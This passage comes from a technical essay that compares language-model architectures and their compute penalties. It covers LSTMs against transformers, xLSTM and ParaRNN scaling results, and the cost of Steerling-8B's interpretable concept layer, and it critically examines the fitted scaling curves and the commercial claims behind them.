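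In a smaller comparison, Seo and colleagues trained a hybrid with 312 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. They retrained two published designs on the same data, a transformer with 410 million parameters and a Mamba with 370 million. The hybrid averaged 44.1% on six language benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for the transformer and 41.9% for the Mamba. The hybrid's learning rate came from a search on a smaller hybrid, while the other two models had a different initialisation and differing optimizer settings. Seo and colleagues say the test was meant to show that a transferred learning rate produces a competitive model, and they don't claim that the hybrid is the better architecture.

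## LSTMs and transformers as training compute grows

Most of the studies so far compared architectures at one size or over a narrow range of sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT found that the gap between the LSTM and the transformer widens as training compute grows. Among these cases, this is the strongest evidence that the LSTM's disadvantage comes from its architecture rather than from differences in tuning and research. But they tested a plain LSTM, much like the one that Melis and colleagues re-tuned in 2017, and recurrent networks with newer components don't show the same widening gap.

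### A penalty that changes with compute

Researchers usually report compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute. Suppose an old method needs C operations to reach some loss and a new method needs C / f(C). Then f(C) is the gain at that scale. If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the new method always halves the compute. A different method might have a gain of 2 in small runs and 1,000 in large ones. When the old method is an LSTM and the new one is a transformer, f(C) is the LSTM's compute penalty.

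They trained three kinds of model on the same web text:

- The LSTM has one layer, and most of its settings come from the 2017 re-tuning.
- The "retro" transformer has an older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule, similar to those of the first transformers.
- The modern transformer has the current versions of those four components and is otherwise identical to the retro one.

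The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million, so even the largest were hundreds of times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter hybrids discussed earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues searched for learning rates separately for each architecture. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight rates in short runs with 5% of the usual number of tokens. They then fitted a curve relating the estimated best rate to model size and used it to set the rates for the full runs. They also removed dropout from the LSTM's 2017 recipe. Dropout had helped on small datasets, but here it raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

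They then fitted the best losses at each level of compute with the formula

L − 1.9 = a C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss, which no model can get below on this text, and α is the scaling exponent.

| Model | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much. The curves for the retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the retro transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one to reach a loss of 5.3.

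The growth of the penalty follows from the exponents. If a transformer trained with C operations and an LSTM trained with P × C operations have the same loss, then P is proportional to

C^(α_T/α_L − 1),

where α_T and α_L are the exponents of the transformer and the LSTM. With 0.093 and 0.067, the power is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the LSTM's penalty by about 2.4.

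Other estimates are broadly compatible with a large penalty. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 20- to 50-fold penalty at around 10¹⁹ operations, and a study of speech models in which transformers also had the steeper curve. They also cite a 60-fold gain from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but that paper estimates only a 7.2-fold gain, so it supports a large penalty less than they suggest.

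### Why a growing gap is harder to blame on tuning

A constant penalty could easily come from improvements that researchers haven't yet made. Suppose an LSTM needs 8 times the transformer's compute at every scale. Three improvements that each halve its compute would close the gap, and a field that works on an architecture for years may well find three. If the penalty grows with compute, the same three improvements close the gap at only one scale. With the MIT exponents, the penalty would be 2.4 at ten times that scale's compute and about 15 at a thousand times. To close the gap at every scale, researchers would need improvements that help more as compute grows.

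Such improvements seem to be uncommon. Replacing four components of the retro transformer raised its exponent by 0.004, while the LSTM's exponent is 0.026 below the modern transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues also compared two optimizers, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and found that the transformer's loss scaled similarly with both.

But a growing gap can also come from a training recipe that gets worse as models get larger, and this happened with transformers. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and comparatively little on more training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, now called Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at moderate scales and diverge at large ones. A team that followed the 2020 rule would therefore have fallen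 further behind a team using the 2022 rule as their budgets grew, even with the same architecture.

Later work traced the 2020 error partly to small models, an incomplete parameter count, and a fixed-length warmup in the learning-rate schedule. Nobody has searched as hard for similar errors in LSTM training. Gundlach and colleagues report finding very little literature on scaling LSTMs and say that extensive searches at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. They point out that working out how to scale transformers "took many years of progress in the machine learning community."

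### Where the gains since 2012 came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It attributed about 20% of that progress to the transformer, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. If the rest came from steady, smaller improvements, most of a modern transformer's efficiency would come from later research, and an LSTM that had not received the same effort would be at a huge disadvantage.

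Gundlach and colleagues split the gain very differently. They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. The move to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the change from the 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling accounts for a factor of 3.7. Dividing 3,360 by both leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else they counted.

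That 2.6 includes the gain from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many alternative feed-forward layers. Gundlach and colleagues took this gain, a factor of 2, from other papers and say they included it in their totals. Dividing by that 2 leaves about 1.3, close to the 1.33 they measured between the retro and modern transformers.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total on a log scale |
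|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 | 9% |
| Activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule | about 1.3 | 3% |

If this is right, the earlier paper wrongly attributed the transformer's growing advantage to a series of new inventions. If nobody had improved the transformer after 2017 but training compute had kept growing, its lead over the LSTM would still have grown every year. An analysis that assumed a fixed gain from the transformer would have attributed that growth to later algorithms.

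The last two rows of the table are less certain than they appear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two estimates of the mixture-of-experts gain, 7 at 10²² operations and 20 at 10²⁰. The higher estimate is at the lower compute, even though both source papers found that the gain grows with compute. The 1.33 comes from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, and the LSTM's penalty was 5.9 instead of 7.9. Using 2.7 and 7 would give about 19 for everything else, much more than 2.6 but still far below 352.

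The four component changes also show how ablations can exaggerate the value of later work. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted one component at a time, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but when they reverted all four together, the total gain was only a factor of 1.33. They suggest that an old part performs worse inside a modern system than it did in its original system. Multiplying published gains will probably overestimate the value of accumulated tweaks.

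### What the accounting leaves out

The remaining factor of 2.6 doesn't cover all later work on transformers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded better training data and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because the available estimates were too uncertain. They put the gain from data at up to a factor of 3 and the gain from tokenizers at about 1.7. Neither is specific to transformers, so an LSTM trained today could use both.

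Software and hardware optimisation matters more for comparing architectures, and a count of operations leaves out nearly all of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, guesses that such optimisation could give a 20-fold gain over a hasty first implementation. It also lists methods that made long inputs practical, which the MIT accounting omits as well.

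Matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, now costs about $73 instead of $43,000. The essay roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), learning algorithms (5) and optimisation (2.5). These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that a modest reduction in the number of operations is compatible with a very large fall in cost. An alternative architecture with slow code and unsuitable chips would miss part of that fall.

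These measurements also omit stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that newer normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules add little efficiency in small runs but make training more reliable. A large run that fails has no loss to compare, so a change that prevents failures could matter far more than its measured efficiency gain.

The retro transformer also benefited from recent research, because only four of its components are old. Its optimizer, initialisation and most other settings are the same as the modern transformer's, and Gundlach and colleagues took them from a recent scaling study and a 2025 Stanford course. Part of the factor of 352 may therefore be due to a combination of settings that nobody had in 2017.

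### How far the fitted curves can be trusted

The factors of 352 and 3,360 depend on a very long extrapolation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations, and the budget of 1.3 × 10²² is about 100,000 times larger. The fits use only results from 10¹⁶ operations upward, so the LSTM's exponent comes from roughly a tenfold range of compute. Even the penalty of 29 seems to be extrapolated, because the LSTM's fitted curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

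Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total was by changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the coefficient a fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, since changing α alone also shifts the predicted losses at scales where they had measurements. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations and changed only the slope beyond it, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Every value in this 74-fold range still implies a very large advantage for the transformer.

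The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The penalties at smaller scales have changed less. Forethought quotes 6, 28 and 91 from an earlier version, and the current version gives 7.9, 29 and 77.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the LSTM's exponent reflects the architecture or how the models were trained and enlarged. Three features of the experiment could have hurt the performance of larger LSTMs more than that of smaller ones.

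The learning-rate search covered widths up to 256. All the transformers fell within that range, but the four largest LSTMs were wider, up to 384, so they used learning rates extrapolated from smaller models. A wrong rate can badly hurt a recurrent network's performance. Mamba, for example, works on recall tasks only within a narrow range of rates, although nobody has shown that this LSTM is as sensitive.

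The training signal went back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of each sequence. Melis and colleagues got better results in 2019 with a revised recipe that, among other changes, doubled a similar limit. Larger LSTMs have more room to store distant context, so the 32-token limit may have hurt their results more than those of smaller LSTMs.

The LSTMs also grew only in width. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so at width 384 the table of token representations takes up 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. Most of the largest LSTM's compute therefore went into scoring the vocabulary rather than processing the text. The transformer gained layers as it got wider, reaching 16 at width 256, and those layers hold more than half of its 29 million parameters.

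Gundlach and colleagues tested a second LSTM layer, which raised the loss at every size and lowered the exponent. So stacking plain LSTM layers wouldn't have closed the gap. Current recurrent language models instead put recurrent cells into blocks like the transformer's, with feed-forward layers between them. The MIT study deliberately left out these later designs.

### xLSTM, a modernised LSTM

The best-known of these designs comes from a group in Linz, Austria, that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors. *xLSTM* (2024) introduced exponential gating, which lets a new input outweigh what the cell already stores, and a memory stored as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. In its ablations, both changes contributed to the improvement over the original LSTM. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) scaled the design to 7 billion parameters and reported results comparable to those of other language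 models of that size.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) supplied the comparison missing from the MIT study. It compared 292 transformers based on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, with 380 xLSTMs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. Training them took between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² operations, a range that includes the region where Gundlach and colleagues could only extrapolate. At equal compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss throughout this 30,000-fold range. The MIT curves would give a plain LSTM a penalty of more than 100 at the bottom of the range and several thousand at the top.

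Beck and colleagues also fitted scaling exponents at several ratios of training tokens to parameters. Their exponents are lower than the MIT ones partly because the team fitted the total loss, without subtracting an irreducible part.

| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

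The transformer's exponent is slightly higher at every token-to-parameter ratio, so the xLSTM's advantage would slowly shrink as compute grows. These fits support the claim that the xLSTM has a lower loss at the scales Beck and colleagues tested, but not their claim that it "outscales" transformers. At 22 tokens per parameter, each tenfold increase in compute would shift the ratio of the two models' compute needs by about 16% in the transformer's favour. For the plain LSTM in the MIT study, the same increase multiplied the penalty by 2.4. The xLSTM's exponents are much closer to the transformer's than the plain LSTM's were, and the remaining difference may be within the error of the fits.

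Part of that difference could come from sequence length. Beck and colleagues used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and at a fixed length, attention takes a smaller share of a transformer's compute as the network gets wider. Small transformers would then look worse than they would on shorter sequences, which makes the transformer's curve steeper.

Text length probably also explains much of the xLSTM's lead. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. The best xLSTM for a given budget was larger, because its recurrent layers need fewer operations than attention does on long texts. The xLSTM was still ahead at 2,048 tokens, and its lead grew with text length. The MIT study used only 128 tokens, where attention needs very little computation, so text length favoured the recurrent network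 only in Beck and colleagues' study.

### Who developed the recipe

Most shared-recipe comparisons use the transformer's recipe. This one used the recipe from *xLSTM 7B*, so the transformer was trained with settings chosen for the xLSTM. Beck and colleagues tuned learning rates only for selected sizes and say that tuning the learning rate, batch size and one optimizer setting for every size would have taken considerably more compute. The transformer was also a dense 2023 design, without mixture-of-experts.

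They checked their transformer against independent work. In their runs, the best transformer size grew as compute to the power 0.575, close to the 0.571 found in an earlier scaling study. This makes a gross error in the setup unlikely, but the transformer could still have been slightly worse than it should have been at every size, and closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution, because three of the five authors, including Beck and Hochreiter, work at NXAI, which released xLSTM 7B and benefits commercially when the xLSTM beats the transformer. The five authors have published the code and data behind their analysis, so other researchers can check the fits. But an outside group would still have to train better-tuned transformers to find out how much of the lead depends on the training recipe. The study also measured only loss,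 so it doesn't show whether the xLSTM can retrieve exact details from a long text, the main difficulty for models with a fixed-size state.

### Classical cells in a modern network

The xLSTM in the scaling study differs from the original LSTM in architecture as well as in training. It uses only cells with the matrix memory, which can process a whole text in parallel during training, and alternates them with feed-forward layers as a transformer does. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple, which has no stake in the xLSTM, stayed closer to the original. In *ParaRNN*, they trained adapted versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler gated cell from 2014, with up to 7 billion parameters.

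They first had to remove the main practical obstacle, which is that an LSTM cannot start a step until the previous one finishes. Their method treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations. It starts with a guess for every state and improves all the guesses together using Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the system. Each approximation can be solved in parallel, and three rounds were enough for their cells. This made the computation up to 665 times faster than running the steps in order.

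The method is only practical if the cells are simplified. In an ordinary LSTM, every number in the state can influence every other number at the next step. Danieli and colleagues let each number depend only on its own history and used later feed-forward layers to mix the numbers. They replaced the attention in a transformer with these cells and added a short convolution and a gating mechanism from Mamba.

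At the largest size, both recurrent versions reached a lower perplexity than the transformer:

| Network, about 7 billion parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| LSTM version | 9.16 |
| GRU version | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

Danieli and colleagues followed the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so training each of these models took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations. At that budget, the MIT curves would imply a penalty of more than 2,000 for a plain LSTM, yet Apple's version of the LSTM had a lower perplexity than the transformer.

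The lead is weak evidence that recurrent networks are the better design. At 7 billion parameters, the transformer's loss was 0.10 higher than Mamba-2's. That is a large gap for two designs that other comparisons have found to be close, so the transformer may have been poorly tuned at that size. Benchmark results were also mixed. On WinoGrande, a reasoning test, the transformer scored 61.5% and the LSTM version 57.7%, while on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the LSTM version led by 37.5% to 34.3%. But a tuning error would have to be enormous to hide a penalty of 2,000.

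The NXAI and Apple results suggest that the widening gap is specific to the plain LSTM, not common to all recurrent networks. They don't show how much of the gap comes from unequal effort. Normalisation, feed-forward layers and a better training recipe are the kind of improvements that years of research produce for any popular architecture, although these ones came largely from work on transformers. A matrix memory, or a state whose parts no longer interact, changes the design itself. To separate the effects of effort and design, someone would have to put the original LSTM cell into a modern network and repeat the MIT experiment. If the exponent rose to the transformer's, the cell wasn't what caused the gap. If it stayed near 0.067, the modern recurrent networks caught up because their designers replaced the cell.

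## Steerling-8B and the cost of a built-in concept layer

LSTMs and transformers differ so much that researchers struggle to say how much of the gap between them comes from unequal research. A design that keeps the transformer and adds one part, as Steerling-8B does, is easier to judge. This language model from Guide Labs has 8 billion parameters and is interpretable by design, meaning that its developers constrained its structure and training so that people can understand its computation.

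Guide Labs announced the model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026). The technical report published that June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), compared models with and without the concept layer and concluded that the layer imposes a small cost that stays fixed as models scale. The comparison is cleaner than most, but the fitted curves don't show a fixed cost, and the published numbers aren't enough to determine how large the cost is.

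### How the concept layer works

At each position in a text, a transformer produces a vector (a list of numbers), h. Its output layer multiplies h by a vector W_y for every token y in the vocabulary, and the result is that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k combines the vectors of 33,732 labelled concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. A small network gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1.
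- u combines the vectors of 101,196 other concepts, which the model learned without labels.
- ε is the remainder, the part of h that the concepts don't account for.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. A user can see how much each concept added to a particular token's score, and can raise or lower a concept to change what the model writes.

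An automatic pipeline called Atlas produced the labels by dividing the training text into about 11 billion short chunks and listing the concepts in each one. During training, Steerling-8B learns to detect these concepts as well as to predict text. Training also sometimes drops the remainder at random, which pushes the model to rely on its concepts.

Because ε is defined as whatever is left over, the three parts always add up to h. In the finished model, the output layer therefore receives the same vector as it would without the concept layer. The concept layer's drawbacks come from the extra training objectives, the random dropping and the additional computation, not from forcing all information through concepts.

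Madsen and colleagues tested the stricter version, with no remainder, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its loss stayed well above the normal version's throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the normal version. They kept the remainder because they didn't know how the performance gap would grow with scale.

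Part of this disadvantage may come from the training setup rather than from the concepts. In the default configuration, no training signal passes back to the transformer through the unlabelled concepts' own predictions, so without the remainder, much of the signal from text prediction would never reach the transformer. Guide Labs also reported that removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results don't conflict, because that model's training had included running without the remainder.

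### The matched pairs

The scaling study covers four model families: autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. Autoregressive models, which include most language models, predict one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens and, in this design, generate text in blocks of 64 tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model with the concept layer.

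Madsen and colleagues trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses to estimate the best model size and its loss. They fitted a power law, L = a C^α, to these four minimum losses. They estimated the irreducible loss with a separate fit to all the runs.

| Family | Scaling exponent α | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
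|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Taken literally, the fits imply that the concept layer makes loss fall faster with compute and lowers the irreducible loss. The lower irreducible loss can't be a real benefit for the autoregressive pair, because both models predict the same text and the text's unpredictability determines that loss. The wide intervals show that these runs provide little information about the irreducible loss.

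Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes the curves with and without concepts as parallel, with a small constant gap. The steeper slopes conflict with this description, since parallel curves would need equal exponents and the 90% intervals for the exponents don't overlap within each pair.

As with the LSTM and the transformer, unequal exponents mean that the compute penalty changes with scale. If the plain autoregressive model uses C operations, the concept version's penalty is proportional to

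C^(0.060/0.070 − 1) = C^(−0.143).

If compute increased a thousandfold, the penalty would fall by a factor of about 2.7. For the diffusion pair, the same calculation gives an exponent of −0.264, and the penalty would fall by a factor of 6.2. If these trends continued, the concept models would eventually need less compute than the plain ones.

A "fixed offset" in loss wouldn't give a constant compute penalty either, because the penalty would grow as loss falls. With an exponent of −0.060, a model that is 0.1 behind when the plain model's loss is 3.0 needs about 1.7 times as much compute to catch up, and about 1.9 times as much if it is still 0.1 behind when the plain model reaches 2.5.

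The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude stated in the technical report. The budgets listed there run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a 50-fold range. The budgets for the two members of each pair overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Over that tenfold range, the autoregressive exponents imply that the penalty fell by a factor of only 1.4.

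The diffusion exponents also depend on the loss measure. Madsen and colleagues scored the plain diffusion models in four ways, which differ mainly in how many tokens they hide, and got exponents from −0.039 to −0.071. That range is wider than the gap between the two diffusion families. The researchers used the same measure for both families, so the comparison is still fair, but the size of the gap might change with another measure.

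### The burden on small models

Madsen and colleagues warn that the concept models' slopes are probably too steep. Models of every size have the same library of concepts, which is disproportionately large for the smallest ones. The table shows the layer's share of all parameters, along with compute per training token relative to the plain model, calculated from the report's formulas and model dimensions.

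| Transformer size | Concept layer's share of parameters | Relative compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 2.9 |
| 85 million | 55% | 1.5 |
| 200 million | 38% | 1.3 |
| 800 million | 18% | 1.14 |
| 3 billion | 7% | 1.06 |
| 8 billion | 4% | 1.03 |

This overhead explains some of the steepening. By the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the best plain model has roughly 200 million parameters at 10¹⁹ operations and 800 million at 10²⁰. If the concept layer's only effect were to use compute, the penalty would fall from about 1.3 to 1.14 between those budgets. On a logarithmic scale, that 1.15-fold fall is less than half of the full 1.4-fold fall. The rest could come from small models using capacity on thousands of concepts they can't represent well, or from error in power laws fitted to four points.

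Neither explanation suggests that the concept models would keep gaining on the plain ones. An overhead of 3% can hardly fall any further. Extending the steep slope is also risky, because the simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B and the actual loss was 2.72. The fit with an irreducible loss came much closer, predicting 2.61.

The concept layer's parameter overhead shrinks with scale only because the concept library stays the same size. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% of parameters in the largest models. But a more capable model may use distinctions that the library's 33,732 labels don't cover, and if the library grew with the model, its share of parameters would fall less.

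### The size of the penalty

The lowest loss at each budget would give the penalty directly, but Madsen and colleagues only plot these values and don't list them. The exponents show how the penalty changes with scale but not how large it is, because its size depends on the coefficients a, which they don't list either.

If the concept layer left learning per token unchanged, the penalty would equal its compute overhead, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.14 at 10²⁰, and 1.03 for a model the size of Steerling-8B. The real penalty could be higher, since the concept objectives compete with text prediction for the model's capacity.

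It could also be lower, because the concept labels are extra information. The model that assigned them is built on a pretrained text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters. The concept models may gain some of its knowledge by learning to reproduce its labels, and the plain models get no such help. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for labelling. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token for running a model, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, which is only about 2% of Steerling-8B's training compute.

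No otherwise identical model without the concept layer exists for Steerling-8B, so nobody has measured the layer's penalty at 8 billion parameters. The forecast was accurate, but it can't be used to estimate that penalty because it compares Steerling-8B only with smaller concept models. The forecast error of 0.11 is also larger than it looks, because at the fitted exponent of −0.072 it corresponds to about 1.8 times the training compute, and to more if the curve flattens at large scale. The shortfall may be due to Steerling-8B's data mixture and training schedule, which differed from those of the small models.

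### Inherited research effort

The concept layer is at the end of the network, so everything before it can be a standard transformer. The models in the scaling study use rotary position encoding, SwiGLU, RMSNorm and QK-Norm, all products of earlier transformer research. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues used the usual settings for batch size, learning rate, optimizer and weight decay unchanged. An interpretable model of this kind therefore benefits from most of the work that has gone into transformers, more than a design that changes every layer, such as a transformer with most of its weights forced to zero.

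Comparing models trained with the same recipe is therefore much fairer here than it was for the more radical variants that Narang and colleagues tested. The recipe suits the plain transformer, and the concept model is nearly the same network. The autoregressive pair benefits most from reusing an established recipe, because diffusion language models are newer and researchers know less about how to train them.

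Some tuning was still unequal, and it went to the model that Guide Labs wanted to build. The technical report describes seven small experiments on a diffusion model with concepts, each comparing two options for one setting:

- the number of tokens in a block
- how many tokens to hide during training
- the number of unlabelled concepts
- whether to compress those concepts' vectors
- whether to keep the remainder
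- how often to replace predicted labelled concepts with the true labels
- how often to replace the unlabelled part with its ideal value.

This probably gave the concept models little unfair advantage in loss, because most of the options barely affected it. The larger block did lower loss, but the plain diffusion models use the same block size. The autoregressive concept models may have been at a disadvantage, because they used concept settings that Madsen and colleagues had tested only on diffusion models. None of the seven experiments varied the size of the labelled library or the weights of the concept objectives, which all stayed at 1, so further work on the layer could still reduce how much it hurts performance.

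The learning rate is a more serious weakness. All four families used the same peak rate, 0.0004, at every size from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues found that the best rate for transformers and Mamba usually falls as the network gets wider, so a single rate can't be ideal for all these models. Much of the error should cancel within a pair, and QK-Norm makes transformers less sensitive to the rate. But the concept models have additional objectives and might do best at a different rate. With an exponent of −0.060, a 1% increase in one model's loss is equivalent to dividing its compute by 1.18. An error of that size would outweigh the concept layer's computational overhead at 800 million parameters.

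### A setting that failed at full scale

Steerling-8B's training shows how much an unfamiliar design can lose through one badly chosen setting. A diffusion model learns from text with some tokens hidden, and its developers have to decide how many to hide. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, gradually raising the average share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% gave a very slightly lower loss than hiding a random share throughout. Madsen and colleagues chose the rising schedule for the full run.

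Halfway through that run, as the schedule passed 50%, scores on the knowledge test MMLU began to fall, eventually dropping about a quarter from their peak. To check the cause, the team continued training from the final checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens, once with each approach. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with random shares but fell to 28.0% with heavy hiding. The scaling study used random shares for both diffusion families, so this mistake didn't affect the matched pairs.

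A team training an ordinary autoregressive model doesn't face this choice, because the objective is always to predict the next token. The setback came mostly from using a less developed training method, not from the concept layer. But if Guide Labs had stopped there and compared the result with a standard transformer, the comparison would still have made interpretable models look worse.

### Comparison with models trained on more compute

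The best-known claim about Steerling-8B is that its average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics is within about 10% of that of similar models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The compute figures come from Guide Labs.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
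| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's score is 11% lower than the six other models' average of 57.8. That average includes two older models, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, which score below Steerling-8B. The other four average 62.4, and Steerling-8B's score is 17% lower than that. Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, it averages 61.8, compared with 64.0 for LLaMA2 and 64.3 for DeepSeek.

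LLaDA is the most relevant comparison because it is also a diffusion model. It used about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B and scored 10 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with the technical report's statement that Steerling-8B leads the models trained on comparable budgets. LLaDA also outscored LLaMA3, which used about eight times as much compute as LLaDA. When models come from different developers, data and training recipes clearly matter so much that compute alone predicts little about their scores.

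Steerling-8B's scores changed greatly when its training recipe changed, though its architecture stayed essentially the same. After the main run, Madsen and colleagues trained it on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and without the heavy hiding. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. Its average over a slightly different set of seven benchmarks rose by 10 points, which is about the size of LLaDA's lead.

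The testing conditions also varied, since the scores for the other models come mostly from their developers' reports. OLMo 2 scored 79.8% on ARC-Challenge, while every other model in the table scored between 45% and 54%. This gap may reflect a different way of asking the questions. The 10% claim applies only to the base model. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, 26% below the average of five comparable models.

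These comparisons are evidence that a language model can have a concept layer and still be useful. They don't show how much the layer reduces performance, or whether interpretability is why Steerling-8B falls short of LLaDA or OLMo 2. The matched pairs are far better evidence of the layer's effect, even though their models are smaller.

### The trade-off as an artefact of design

Guide Labs developed the model, trained the plain models it is compared with, and has a commercial interest in a low penalty. The company has released the base model's weights, so outsiders can study the finished network, but to check the penalty they would have to train their own matched pairs of models.

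Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) did this on a very small scale in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which proposes a general theory of interpretable models and claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They begin by accepting that concepts alone lose information. Concepts computed from the input can't contain more information about the next word than the input does, and they usually contain less. A remainder can supply the missing information.

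The difficulty is that a remainder can take over the concepts' work. If it predicts well by itself, the concept part has little reason to learn, and changing a concept may have no effect on the output. Barbiero and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent this:

- Isolation: the concept part trains as if the remainder didn't exist. Its predictions feed into the full model, but no training signal from the remainder flows back to it.
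- Consistency: changing a concept alters the full model's scores by the same amount as it alters the concept part's scores.

They compared an ordinary language model with four concept models built on a GPT-2 backbone. All five learned from text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Steerling-8B has over 50 times as many labelled concepts and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

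The model with concepts but no remainder had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap. The design that builds isolation into the architecture and encourages consistency through training had the lowest perplexity of the four, ahead of a small imitation of Steerling-8B. Barbiero and colleagues think Steerling's remainder is less useful because training discourages it from carrying information about concepts.

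According to the paper's abstract, the new models match ordinary ones, but according to its results section, they come within a small factor in perplexity. A small difference in perplexity can correspond to a large difference in compute. At a loss of 3.0 and a scaling exponent of −0.060, a 20% higher perplexity corresponds to a difference of about 2.7 times in compute. That exponent comes from a different dataset, so the figure is only an illustration. The experiment covers a single scale, so it can't show whether the penalty shrinks or grows with scale.

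A good remainder also doesn't make the concepts more capable. When Barbiero and colleagues switched off the remainder in their best design, its perplexity rose to about the level of the model that never had one. Much of the full model's accuracy therefore comes from the remainder, which people can't interpret. The trade-off is between accuracy and how much of each prediction the concepts explain.

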